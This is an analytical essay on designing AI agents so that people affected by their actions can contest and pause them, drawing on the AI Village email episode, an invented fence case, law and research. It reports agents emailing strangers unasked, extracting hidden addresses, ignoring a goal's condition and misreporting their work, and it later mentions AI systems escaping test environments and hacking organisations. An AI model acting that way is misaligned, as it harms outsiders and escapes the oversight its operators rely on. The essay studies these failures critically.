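# Designing AI agents whose actions affected people can contest and halt

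## Agents that act on people who gave them no instructions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools that change things in the world. It may send messages, move money, edit records or book a tradesman, and may work for hours or days with nobody watching each step. It takes instructions from one person or organisation, but its actions often affect someone else, who may not know that the agent exists. A system is contestable if people can challenge what it does and get a review that may change the result. Contestability is harder to provide for people affected by an agent than for someone refused a bank loan, who at least knows that a decision was made and which bank made it.

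### The AI Village emails

The non-profit Sage runs the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents, each with its own computer and Gmail account, pursue a goal that the staff set. On 22 December 2025, Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, told the ten participating agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could by the end of the week. An act would count only if its recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

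*Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the AI Digest project's own page on the week, reports that the agents sent hundreds of unrequested thank-you emails to developers and educators. On the first day, two of the agents, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, sent 24 and 11 respectively. Opus found that adding ".patch" to the web address of a code change on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, reveals the author's email address even if their profile hides it. The agents checked that each message had gone out by looking for Gmail's confirmation and then for the new entry in the Sent folder. They did not hold themselves to the condition about appreciation. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts, and the page mentions one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business.

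People complained about the emails. The programmer Dan Abramov wrote that "spamming people is not actually a 'kindness'" and asked Opus to confirm that it had raised the matter with the other agents. Guido van Rossum, who created the Python programming language, replied "Stop." On 26 December Binksmith banned the agents from emailing anyone who had not written to them first.

The project's page doesn't reliably show whether the objections or the ban stopped the agents, because its order of events is unreliable. Its narrative, written by a language model, says the agents discovered both complaints at 18:10 on 25 December. If that were right, the agents read the complaints and carried on, since Opus was still sending emails half an hour later. But the programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, extracted that day's logs from the Village's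 replay page. In those logs, Opus lists its email to van Rossum at 10:28 a.m. Pacific time (18:28 UTC), so van Rossum cannot have answered it by 18:10. Opus's reaction to the complaints, quoted on the project's page, is better evidence of when the agents found them. Opus treats the complaints as vindicating "Adam's new policy", which dates from the run of 26 December. The 18:10 entry probably belongs to that day, ten minutes after Binksmith announced the ban.

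On this reading, the operator's rule stopped the emails. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a machine-written history of that agent, supports this, saying that Opus emailed computing pioneers "until Adam stepped in". No published record shows an agent sending more thank-you emails after reading an objection. But the ban was already in force when the agents took up the complaints, so nothing shows that an objection alone would have stopped one. The full event log could establish the order of events to the minute. Researchers can apply for it through AI Digest's *AI Village dataset*, which warns that the summaries contain inaccuracies and that agents misreport what they have done.

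The objections did have an effect, but indirectly, through public anger that led the operator to restrict the agents. Rob Pike, co-creator of the Go programming language, received one of the Christmas emails and publicly posted a furious response. Binksmith told Willison afterwards that the ban followed from Pike's strong negative experience and from a wider reception "more negative than we would have predicted". It helped that the Village ran for only about four hours a day. In the screenshot that Pike posted, Gmail labels the message four hours old, so that day's run had probably ended and the staff had a night to think, which an agent running around the clock would not have given them.

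Pike's fame may also have helped. Some weeks earlier, Claude agents in the Village had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Tekofsky's report for the project, *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, says that most of the emails contained fabricated claims, though only dozens reached a real address. No ban followed, and Binksmith later conceded that the staff should probably have changed the agents' instructions then.

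The agents stopped sending email after the ban but began preparing contributions to other people's open-source projects, which would also have affected strangers. Within 40 minutes, Binksmith extended the ban to code submissions and comments on GitHub.

### The parties

Every case of this kind involves four roles. The agent is the AI system that acts. The principal is the person or organisation it acts for and takes instructions from. The operator runs the agent and can switch it off. An affected party is someone who gave the agent no instructions but whose interests its actions affect. In the Village, the staff were both principal and operator. The remedy was quick because the people who had set the goal could also change the rules. Pike, Abramov and van Rossum were affected parties.

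People on the receiving end have trouble telling these roles apart. Opus signed its emails with the name of its model, and Willison saw comments from people outraged that Anthropic, the company that makes the model, would email strangers. Anthropic had no part in running the experiment and could not have stopped the next email if a recipient had complained to it.

The novelist Robin Sloan (2026), in *Laying it on thick*, noted a sharp rise in emails pitching new projects. He thinks they come from people who give an agent a single instruction to find 500 writers, bloggers and the like, write each a personal message, and send it from the principal's own account. Recipients of these emails see the principal but not the agent. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, described a correspondent that introduced itself as an autonomous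 agent with a server, a digital wallet holding $4.75 and 24 hours to turn that into $10. One of its rules forbade it to borrow its operator's identity. The rule is presumably meant to prevent impersonation, but it can also leave a recipient with nobody to complain to except the agent.

Complaining to the agent may achieve little. Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* reports that the Village's agents are often too occupied with their tasks to read or act on incoming email. A reply address is a channel for objections only if somebody reads the replies.

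### Why the principal's approval does not protect anyone else

The usual safeguard on an agent is an approval prompt. Before a consequential step, the agent shows the principal what it is about to do and waits for approval. Willison complained that the Village's agents emailed real people without any human review. Such review would surely have caught some of the emails.

But an approval prompt lets the principal check an action against their own wishes, and the people affected usually object to those wishes or to the principal's factual mistakes. Opus was roughly following its goal when it wrote to Pike, and it disobeyed no one. A person reviewing its actions who shared that goal and thought a thank-you note harmless would have clicked yes.

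The people who would have approved the Village's emails say they did not foresee how badly recipients would take them. Even afterwards, Binksmith judged that the time wasted was "pretty minimal", and Hawking's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent's Unsolicited 'Act of Kindness'* quotes him defending the observation of agents as valuable in general. Both judgements may be correct, but they come from the party that benefits, while the burden falls on others.

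An agent that wants to contact someone must now submit the recipient and the content through a special tool, and the staff approve the request only if the message would provide substantial value to the recipient. They introduced this rule because the agents often overestimated that value or failed to consider it. The rule is better than an ordinary approval prompt, which isn't based on the recipient's interests. But the staff still have to guess what a stranger would want, and the stranger has no part in the decision.

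Claude Opus 4.5 has averaged 117 computer actions an hour in the Village. No principal could consider each of them, so prompts are workable only if they are limited to the few that matter. If the agent chooses which actions those are, it will miss the ones whose effect on outsiders it has failed to notice.

The principal's approval is still useful, because principals have reputations to keep and may be liable for damage, and many are considerate. But it cannot supply knowledge that only the affected party has.

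### The life of an action

Dividing an action into stages shows when an objection can still help. The logs of the email to Pike show these stages. At 18:37 UTC on Christmas Day, Opus had found Pike's address and meant to thank him, so the action was planned. By 18:42 it had typed the recipient, the subject and six paragraphs of text, and had written in its status note that it had not yet clicked Send. The email was now a pending action, one that the agent has decided on but not yet carried out. At 18:43 Opus clicked Send and reached the commit point, after which an action can no longer be simply withdrawn.

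A committed action becomes settled when its effect is complete, as when a payment reaches the payee's account or, here, when the email reached Pike's inbox. After that, reversal can restore the earlier state, or compensation can make up for an effect that can't be reversed. Pike has read the email and that can't be reversed, but an apology would be modest compensation.

The agent sent the message about six minutes after finding Pike's address. If he had objected in that time, the agent could have discarded the draft without affecting anyone. He could not object because he learned of the email only when he received it.

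Most tasks consist of many such actions at different stages, so stopping partway can leave some finished and others not. Google Cloud gives the example of an agent that crashes after paying a vendor but before updating the payment record. It proposes grouping related steps into a unit that either completes or rolls back, with "undo stacks" that let the system retrace the agent's actions. This is sensible for records the operator controls, but it helps less with steps that have already reached the outside world, because undoing those requires someone else's cooperation.

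### The fence

The rest of this discussion uses an invented case. The property manager of a small block of flats uses an agent that a software company runs. The manager is the principal and the company is the operator. On Monday the manager tells the agent to have the old fence along the eastern edge of the garden taken down. The manager's file lists the fence as belonging to the block, but the man next door believes it is his. Nobody has asked him, and he may be right or wrong.

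The agent spends three days on the arrangements, and the crew comes on the fourth.

| Action | When | Commit point | What is still possible afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books a contractor for $2,400 | Monday morning | The contractor accepts the job | Cancelling on the contractor's terms |
| Pays a $600 deposit | Monday afternoon | The agent authorises the payment | Seeking a refund, which depends on the contractor and the means of payment |
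| Writes to the tenants about noise and access | Tuesday | The agent sends the message | Sending a correction |
| Schedules the removal for 8 a.m. on Thursday | Wednesday morning | The contractor's deadline for free changes passes, at 5 p.m. on Wednesday | Calling off the crew, for a fee, until work starts |
| The crew takes down the fence | Thursday, 8 a.m. | The first panel comes off | Rebuilding the fence, or paying for it |

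Only the action in the last row touches the neighbour's property, but the earlier ones matter to him because each makes it harder for the manager to stop. On Monday morning, the manager can act on an objection with a phone call. By Wednesday evening, doing so could mean losing a deposit and paying a cancellation fee, and the tenants have made plans around the work. The manager is likely to become less willing to listen at about the same rate as stopping becomes harder.

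The last row also differs in who acts. The agent arranges for a contractor to take down the fence and has nothing left to do from Wednesday evening. Switching it off that night would not save any of the fence, since the crew would still arrive at eight.

Asking the manager to approve every step would not have helped the neighbour. If the agent had asked, "Pay a $600 deposit for removal of the east fence?", the manager would have said yes, because the question accurately describes what the manager wants. It doesn't mention who owns the fence, because neither the manager nor the agent has any doubt about that. The neighbour disputes the ownership, but the agent's only message about the work goes to the tenants.

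Suppose one of them mentions it to him over the wall on Tuesday evening, and he wants the work to stop. He is not a customer of the software company and has no contract with the manager, so it is unclear whether he has standing, meaning a right to have his objection considered, and whether a tenant who merely likes the fence would have it too. He heard only by luck, so someone would have to decide what notice he should have had and from whom. His objection window is the time between that notice and the commit point, and on the agent's timetable it could be two days or no time at all. If he objects in time, a halt might cover only the removal or everything the agent is doing for the block, including an unrelated boiler repair. Someone must then judge whose fence it is, or at least whether the work can wait until a person with authority has looked. The agent seems a poor choice for this because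 it acts for the other side. If he doesn't hear until Thursday, when half the panels are in a skip, someone must work out what can still be put back and who pays for the rest.

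## What contestability means and what designers have asked for

The neighbour who wants the fence left alone needs the manager's arrangements to be contestable, so that he can challenge the removal and get a review that may change the result. If someone reads his email and answers that the manager never changes a booking, his review could not have saved the fence. To keep a review from being a mere formality, *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) adds that reviewers must have access to the record and that the provider must not choose which challenges to hear.

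Scholars use the term more broadly or more narrowly than this. *Contestable Artificial Intelligence* (Alfrink, 2024), a thesis on public-sector systems, defines it as "openness and responsivity to dispute", which also covers disputes about how developers build a system. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) defines it as giving someone enough information to demand that a decision be revoked. That definition suits a refused loan, but it leaves out the neighbour's most urgent concern, whether the crew will wait while somebody considers his claim. It would also be satisfied if he had a copy of the manager's file but nobody to send his objection to.

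### Explanation, consent, oversight, complaints and vetoes

People can receive an explanation of a decision and still be unable to contest it, although researchers often treat explanation as the route to contestability. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) defines explainability as providing information about a system's logic, main parameters and purposes. In *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (2025), Dignum, Michael and colleagues give the example of a bank that refuses a loan and explains that it took the applicant's age into account. The explanation may even point to unlawful discrimination, but it does not oblige the bank to defend the refusal or reconsider it.

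Explanations can also be poor evidence that a decision was wrong. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) show in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* that the standard methods can reveal errors in cases similar to the applicant's without showing an error in hers. For example, she might learn that asking for a larger loan would have raised her chances. That suggests a fault somewhere in the model, but the decision to refuse her loan could still be correct.

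The neighbour, however, can contest the fence's removal without an explanation of how the agent reasons. He needs to know that a crew is coming on Thursday. It would also help him to know that the manager's file lists the fence as belonging to the block, because that is the claim he has to disprove.

Consent is permission given in advance, and it is separate from the right to contest. A tenant whose lease allows building work has consented to it but may have no way to dispute a particular job. A neighbour who never agreed to the work could still have a right to contest it. Under EU data-protection law, someone who has explicitly agreed to an automated decision can still contest it.

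Human oversight means that a person on the principal's or operator's side watches the system and can step in. Approval prompts are one form of it, and they don't help the neighbour. Neither does the stop function that the EU's AI Act requires in high-risk systems, because it is meant for the people supervising them. Overseers may also be ineffective. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends checking their authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that oversight could leave affected people worse off if nobody assesses whether it is effective. An agent could also work unwatched for three days and still be contestable, if an objection made it put the removal on hold and brought in someone able to cancel the job.

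*Put Dialectics into the Machine* (Sarra, 2020) distinguishes contesting a decision from generic opposition to its outcome; contesting involves an exchange of reasons about the case. Guido van Rossum's "Stop" to the AI Village was a complaint, because he had a channel but nobody owed him a review or an answer. People may not use a channel they think will achieve nothing. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) cites a survey by Myers West in which 245 users had chosen not to appeal, some because they expected no response.

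A veto stops an action whatever its merits. If the law required the neighbour's signature before anyone touched a boundary fence, he could block the removal without giving a reason. Contestability gives him a review, which he can lose. If the deeds show that the fence belongs to the block, the crew should still remove it, perhaps a few days late. Principals will probably accept this more readily than a veto, but the choice of reviewer becomes very important.

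### From a legal right to a design requirement

The best-known legal basis for contesting automated decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, which took effect in 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view, and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must provide the safeguards.

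The neighbour would get little from this. The manager, who is human, decided to take the fence down. The GDPR protects people only in respect of their personal data, and the agent may hold none about the neighbour. Even if a court accepted that the agent had made an automated decision about him, the right to contest in paragraph 3 would not apply, because he has no contract with the manager and has not consented to anything. He would have to argue instead that the general prohibition covered his case.

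Article 22 may also change. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, originally included a proposal that the digital-rights group EDRi believes would have weakened the article. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft of the member states' first compromise text no longer contained that proposal. The member states settled their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and will next negotiate with the other EU institutions (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

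Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for significant decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems. Someone who believes that such a decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't provide for a review, and it wouldn't cover the fence, because the Act's list of high-risk uses concerns matters such as hiring, credit scoring and policing.

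Legal scholars then asked how designers could build the right to contest into systems. Almada's *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) treats human intervention as a means for people to protect their rights and interests, and works towards systems that are built to be contestable. In a passage that *Designing for Contestation* quotes, Almada says a design should at least let "users and third parties" effectively seek human intervention in a given decision. That goes further than Article 22(3), because a third party, such as the neighbour, need not have any relationship with the organisation.

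In the United States, regulatory proposals focused on governing whole systems, for instance through audits. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argued for an individual right as well, based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government acts against someone. They looked for models in existing schemes that handle large numbers of private disputes, such as those over credit-card charges and online copyright claims. Due process suits early objections better than Article 22(3) does. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* notes that the US Supreme Court requires interested parties to be notified while a matter is still pending and given a chance to object, whereas Article 22(3) sets no time for the challenge. But due process binds governments, so it would not require a property manager to notify anyone.

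### Five features and six practices

In 2022, Alfrink and three colleagues reviewed the academic literature on contestable AI and combined its proposals into a design framework. The framework consists of five features of a system and six practices for the people who develop and supervise it. The fence example illustrates what each feature would involve for an agent.

Built-in safeguards limit what a system can do on its own. One proposal is to have a second system, outside the organisation's control, check its decisions and refer any disagreement to a person. Before booking demolition work on a boundary, the property manager's agent could compare the manager's file with the land register and, if the two conflict, stop and ask. Of the five features, built-in safeguards are the only one that would protect a neighbour who never hears about the job. The register check has limits, since registers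 often do not record who owns a fence.

Interactive control allows people to override a decision or add to the information behind it. In the framework, it is mainly for the organisation's own staff, so the manager could correct the ownership entry or cancel the booking. A broader version would let the neighbour mark the entry as disputed and require the agent to treat it as such.

Explanations of system behaviour should tell people that a decision has been made, how they can contest it and why the organisation considers it right. The neighbour would get a letter with the removal date, the file entry the manager relies on, and a number to call. He does not need to know how the language model picked the contractor.

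Human review and intervention requests come closest to contestability as defined above. Whoever answers that number must have the authority to call off the crew, and must look at the neighbour's evidence and respond to it. Lawfare recommends letting people who challenge government systems present relevant facts that the automated process left out, which here would include the neighbour's deed. The framework also lets others act on his behalf, and provides for a new decision, reversal or compensation if he succeeds.

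Tools for scrutiny let outsiders examine a system as a whole. The software company that runs the agent might publish how many boundary jobs its agents arrange and how often neighbours object. These figures would come too late to help with any one fence, but a residents' group could use them to show that managers' files are often wrong about boundaries.

The six practices fall mostly to the software company. It would anticipate harms and set limits before building anything (ex-ante safeguards). It would also invite affected people to argue about the design. In the framework, this is called an agonistic approach because it treats conflict as useful. Quality assurance during development means testing the agent with these people in mind, and after deployment it means monitoring the agent and using objections to correct it. Risk mitigation includes training property managers in what the agent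 does badly, and third-party oversight lets regulators or civil-society groups inspect it. The company might have learned from a few conversations with neighbours during development that boundaries need special care.

Nobody has shown that the framework works as a whole. It draws on a small sample of papers, many of which recommend untested measures, and it is offered for trial in particular settings.

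### A formal definition and its weaknesses

Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, set out to give contestability a rigorous formal definition. In their notation, a system A takes an input x from a set X and produces a decision d = A(x). A function E turns that decision into an explanation r = E(d). S is the set of stakeholders and C the set of challenges available. The expression φ(c, d, A) is true if the challenge c succeeds, either by correcting the decision or by changing the system, for example through a model update or an audit. The system is contestable if

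There exist E and C such that, for every s in S, there are an x in X and a c in C for which φ(c, d, A) is true, where d = A(x) and r = E(d).

The system condition holds if some method of explaining decisions and some set of challenges let every stakeholder succeed in at least one challenge to at least one decision. The explanation condition holds if each decision has an explanation that every stakeholder, given their abilities, can turn into a challenge. The overall score is a weighted sum of these two conditions and the lowest success rate of any stakeholder.

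The system condition is too easy to meet. If the software company lets the neighbour correct the spelling of his name but rejects every objection about the fence, the condition still holds for him because one of his challenges succeeded. Taken literally, the formula is even weaker. The stakeholder s does not appear in φ, so one successful challenge by the manager would satisfy the condition for everybody.

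Including the worst-off stakeholder's success rate in the score helps, but an operator could raise that rate by granting every challenge, and would lower it by correctly rejecting one from a neighbour who had misread his deeds. If the neighbour never hears of the job, he makes no challenges, so there is no rate to calculate. In a weighted sum, good results can also offset a bad one. With equal weights, a system that meets both conditions gets at least two-thirds of the maximum score, even if one group of stakeholders almost always loses.

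For an agent, the most serious omission from the formulas is time. Moreira and colleagues list speed among the limits on contestability, noting that nobody can challenge a trading bot's actions as they happen. But if the neighbour's objection led to an audit a month after the fence had gone, the formulas would still count the challenge as a success.

Freiesleben and colleagues avoid rewarding unfounded challenges by defining contestability in terms of error. A decision is contestable if it is wrong by the decision-maker's own principles, or if it misjudges what the facts about the person warrant. They identify three kinds of evidence that should lead to a reversal: incorrect information about the person, overlooked information that would have changed the outcome, and conflicting predictions from equally good models. If the manager's principle is to remove only the block's own fences, the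 neighbour has a strong case based on incorrect information if the file is wrong, and no case if it is right. They deliberately exclude objections to the principles themselves, so he could not use their scheme to argue that a manager should talk to the people next door before demolishing any boundary fence, whoever owns it.

A better condition for agents would cover every consequential action instead of requiring one successful example. Everyone affected by such an action could challenge it, and a reviewer with the power to cancel the action would consider the challenge before the commit point. This condition would be hard to meet, and someone would still have to decide which actions are consequential and whom they affect.

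### From single decisions to streams of actions

Most of this work concerns single decisions that people challenge afterwards. Alfrink describes an example from Amsterdam, where cars with cameras read the number plates of parked vehicles and software checks whether the driver has paid. If payment does not arrive within five minutes, a parking inspector looks at four photographs before the city issues a fine. Drivers can view the images on a website and object. The city added the inspector only after it began using the cars, when it became clear that some circumstances might justify an exemption.

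A parking fine is well suited to being contested. The city makes one decision about one car, keeps photographs as evidence and sends the result to the person who has to pay. If it has made a mistake, it can cancel the fine.

The fence job has no equivalent decision. At Claude Opus 4.5's average pace in the AI Village, an agent would take about 2,800 actions in three eight-hour days. The manager decided that the fence should go, and the agent chose the contractor, the date and whom to tell. No one recorded a decision that the neighbour does not own the fence, because the agent took that from the file without considering it. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (2024) lists three possible targets for a challenge: an output, the way a model reached it, and the model as a whole. All three are defined for a model that turns an input into an output, and the neighbour would struggle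 to say which of about 2,800 outputs he objects to.

The affected person also has to find out that there is something to contest. When AI harms identifiable people, those directly affected usually start the challenge, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). But nothing prompts the agent to write to them.

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) audited 63 public documents about agents to see how far they deal with these problems. The documents included 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. For each, they recorded whether a reader could clearly identify particular functions.

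| Function | Clearly present | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tools | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| Traces (records of what the agent did) | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| Checkpoint before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| Contestability | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

The counts for checkpoints and recovery each add up to 62 because one document fell outside the category. The only document with clear contestability is Alfrink and colleagues' 2022 framework, which is not about agents. Many of the "partial" entries mention human review, rollback or feedback but leave out when the review happens or whether an affected person gets an answer.

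These figures do not show how many agents in use are contestable, because the sample was not representative. It included only documents with enough detail about how agents run. One person did most of the coding, and Shi and DiFranzo report no estimate of how far a second coder would have agreed, so the line between "partial" and "unclear" is uncertain. The audit also covers only what is publicly visible. A company may have an appeals process that its technical documentation leaves out, and researchers testing whether an agent can fill in web forms have little reason to discuss appeals. The figure for third parties is harder to attribute to these limits. Thirty documents clearly recognise that agents affect outsiders, but at most one of them clearly describes a way for those outsiders to challenge what happens.

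Shi and DiFranzo also propose checking a single consequential action by following it through seven stages. Permission establishes who authorised what. Here the manager authorised removing the block's fence, which may not be this fence. The action is the step that changes something in the world, in this case scheduling the crew. The trace connects the manager's instruction, the entry in the file and the booking. At the checkpoint, the agent pauses before the action takes effect, while someone can still reject it. Validation tests the action against independent evidence, such as the neighbour's deeds, because running the same model over the same file again would repeat the mistake. Recovery covers what the manager can undo or pay for. Contestation lets an affected person challenge the action and get a review.

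The stages all have to be linked to the same action. A complaints page is little use to the neighbour if he cannot identify the job, so Shi and DiFranzo want each action to have an identifier that outsiders can use without seeing the agent's internal records. A reference number on a letter would do. They also want the agent to pause before actions that affect people other than the principal.

But they place contestation last, after recovery, and most of their advice about it concerns disputes over past events. The neighbour's objection would be most useful at the checkpoint, before 5 p.m. on Wednesday, while the manager can still change the date for free.

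## Who may object, and the case for letting outsiders stop an agent

Suppose the neighbour emails the property manager on Wednesday morning to say that the fence is his. Standing entitles him to have his objection considered, but it doesn't settle whether Thursday's demolition must wait. The manager could meet that obligation by reading the email on Friday, studying the deeds carefully, and apologising, even though the fence would already be gone.

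A right to be heard means someone must consider and answer an objection, but the work can go ahead in the meantime. A power to pause delays the action until a reviewer decides or the pause runs out. A veto blocks the action whatever the reviewer thinks.

Calabresi and Melamed's *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972) helps to place the pause between the other two. Under a property rule, nobody may take what you own without your agreement, while under a liability rule, someone may take it and pay a price that a court sets. If the neighbour owns the fence, he already has the protection of a property rule, which amounts to a veto. But if nobody asks him before the crew arrives, he can only claim the price of a fence afterwards. A pause would let someone find out who owns the fence before the crew takes it down, without giving the neighbour any new right over it.

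### The argument for a power to pause

The case for giving affected people this power rests on four premises:

1. Agents' actions harm people who did not agree to the harm.
2. The principal often lacks the knowledge or the incentive to prevent it.
3. Dealing with an objection beforehand costs less than a remedy afterwards.
4. A pause that turns out to be unjustified costs little.

If all four are true, an affected person should be able to hold up an action until someone has looked at the objection.

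The premise about harm without agreement is too broad. John Stuart Mill observed in *On Liberty* (1859) that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's loss, and that society gives the losers no right to be spared such disappointments. Similarly, a new bakery doesn't need permission from the one across the road. The premise is defensible if limited to interests that law or settled custom already protects, such as property, money, privacy and physical safety. The neighbour's claim to the fence qualifies. But this narrower version can leave out harms that the law doesn't recognise. Rob Pike minded his unwanted thank-you email, but few courts would call it an injury.

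A reader could also fairly ask why agents should face a rule that human managers mostly don't, since a careless manager could send a crew to the wrong fence too. Some laws do restrain people in this way. England's Party Wall etc. Act 1996 requires an owner to notify the neighbour before working on a shared wall, and sends disputes to surveyors, although it doesn't cover wooden fences. And someone who spends three days arranging a job will quite likely visit the garden or talk to the people next door, which an agent won't do unless its designers provide for it. Still, if the argument is sound, it also supports a power to pause careless humans, though that power is easier to build into agents.

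A critic could reply that the principal can find out the relevant facts himself, and he can when they are in a record. The manager can search the land register for a small fee, and he will if he has to pay for every fence he wrongly demolishes. But the neighbour may be relying on an agreement between two previous owners, or on a receipt in his drawer for the panels, and the manager won't look for evidence he has no reason to think exists.

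The agent is also unlikely to make up for what the manager misses. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, recommend training agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action would break the law. They are worried about shopping agents that secretly favour sellers who have a deal with the platform, and loyalty is a sensible remedy for that problem. But if the agent is loyal to the manager and its file says the fence belongs to the block, it has no reason to ask for the neighbour's account.

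### Whether liability afterwards is enough

The most serious alternative to a pause is liability, which lets agents act and makes someone pay for any damage. It adds no work to the jobs that go well. If one fence job in a hundred is on the wrong land, consulting the neighbours every time is wasted effort on the other ninety-nine.

Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) sets out when this reasoning works. Liability works well when the people who act know more about the risks than a regulator would, but badly when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause or are unlikely to be sued. Shavell was comparing liability with safety rules that apply to everyone. A power to pause is less burdensome than such rules because it requires only notice for jobs that nobody objects to. It also uses what the person at risk knows, which neither the manager nor a regulator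 knows.

The neighbour would do better under liability than most people, because he knows whom to sue and the manager can probably afford a fence. But a modest claim may not be worth the time and legal fees, and if he doesn't sue, the manager pays nothing. Even if he won, the money would not bring back a climbing plant that had grown along the fence for twenty years.

Liability can also be very slow. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* includes a dispute in Arkansas, where a scoring tool cut the hours of home care provided through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Nearly half of the beneficiaries suffered sharp cuts in 2016, but the settlement requiring the state to pay damages came in 2023. A similar suit in Idaho began in 2012 and was settled in 2017, but the state had still not fully carried out the settlement in 2026. Compensation can't supply the care people missed years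 earlier. It works much better when someone has only lost money. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a fare, and he complained in 2023. The next year a tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him, despite its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

When a more autonomous agent causes harm, it may be unclear who has to pay for it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI systems had escaped its test environment and used stolen login details to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reported that its models had hacked three other organisations during tests. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that lawsuits are possible but that some legal experts think any criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden. Negligence law makes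 people pay for harm that reasonable care would have prevented. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for liability if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, since a careful company might then owe its victims nothing.

These incidents weaken the case for relying on liability, but they add little to the case for letting outsiders pause an agent. Hugging Face could not have objected in advance to an unannounced break-in. A power to pause helps with actions that an agent takes openly and by mistake, like the fence job.

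Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, protects outsiders, or "third parties," as Riedl and Desai explain. If an agent doesn't disclose that it is acting for someone else, the third party can hold the agent to the contract. If the principal lets the agent appear to have authority, such as by giving it a job title, the third party can rely on that appearance. An agent that exceeds its authority is liable for the third party's resulting loss.

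But these third parties are people who do business with the agent. In the fence case, they include the contractor, who might be able to hold the manager to the $2,400 booking even if the agent had exceeded its budget. The neighbour has made no deal with anyone, so these doctrines don't protect him. The doctrines also may not apply directly to AI agents. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that such systems cannot legally be agents at common law, and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats the doctrines as a guide to which harms to avoid. The duty to disclose the principal is the one most worth extending to the neighbour, because he needs to know whose agent it is before he can object or sue.

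### What an unjustified pause costs

A simple calculation shows how much depends on pauses being cheap. Let p be the probability that an objection is correct, L the loss that a pause would prevent and that no later remedy would make good, and c the cost of pausing. A pause is worthwhile if

p × L > c.

If the neighbour would be $1,500 worse off even after compensation, and postponing the crew on Wednesday evening costs $150, the pause is worthwhile when there is more than a 10% chance that he is right. Before 5 p.m. on Wednesday the manager can change the date for free, so almost any honest objection would justify a short delay.

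Two things could change this result. The cost c may be much larger, as when the agent is about to deliver medicine or meet a legal deadline. And p depends on who uses the power to stop the agent. If anyone can stop a job by sending a message, some people will send one because they want the delay.

### The evidence from copyright takedown

Copyright law already grants this kind of power on a large scale, and Kaminski and Urban looked to it as one model for contesting AI. Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, added in 1998, protects a website that hosts other people's material from liability for their infringements if it promptly removes whatever a copyright owner identifies in a proper notice, even though no court has reviewed the notice.

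The person who posted the material can send a counter-notice. They must state, under penalty of perjury, that they believe in good faith that the removal was a mistake, give their name and address, and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. The website then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the complainant has gone to court. If the poster does nothing, the material stays down.

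Urban, Karaganis and Schofield studied the system in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). They took a random sample from more than 108 million requests made over six months, most of them automated and sent to Google's web search. In 4.2% of the requests, the material did not match the work it was said to infringe. The validity of 28.4% was questionable on other grounds, such as possible fair use or an incomplete notice. Some of these doubtful requests may have been valid, because the researchers judged them from the notices and the linked pages and could not establish who owned what. In a separate sample of requests to Google Image Search, which came largely from individuals and small businesses, about 70% were questionable. After the researchers removed one prolific sender, more than a third of the rest were still questionable.

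Counter-notices did little to correct these errors. The companies that Urban and colleagues interviewed received few counter-notices, and people have good reasons not to send one, since they must reveal their address to an opponent and may provoke a lawsuit.

The rate of abuse on YouTube depends greatly on who has access to its copyright tools. Its first *Copyright Transparency Report* (2021) found that more than 8% of videos targeted through the public web form in the first half of that year were subject to abusive requests, compared with about 0.2% for tools restricted to selected copyright owners. Restricting access does not prevent honest mistakes. Content ID, which automatically matches uploads against selected owners' files, made over 722 million claims in the same six months. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them but won about 60% of those disputes, or roughly 2.2 million mistaken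 claims. Most Content ID claims divert advertising revenue and leave the video up.

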